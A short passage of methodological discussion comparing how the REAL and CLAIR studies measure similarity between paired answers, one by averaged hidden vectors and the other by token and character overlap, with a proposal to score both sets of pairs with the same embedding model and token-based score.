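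The two studies also measure similarity differently. REAL compares averaged hidden vectors, and CLAIR compares tokens and characters. Reddit answers by different people may share few words even when REAL classes them as hard, while CLAIR's revisions share well over half their vocabulary with the originals. Some of REAL's hard pairs could therefore be less alike in wording than the pairs CLAIR treats as poor contrasts. Measuring both sets of pairs with the same embedding model and token-based score would show how much, if at all, the studies disagree about similarity.
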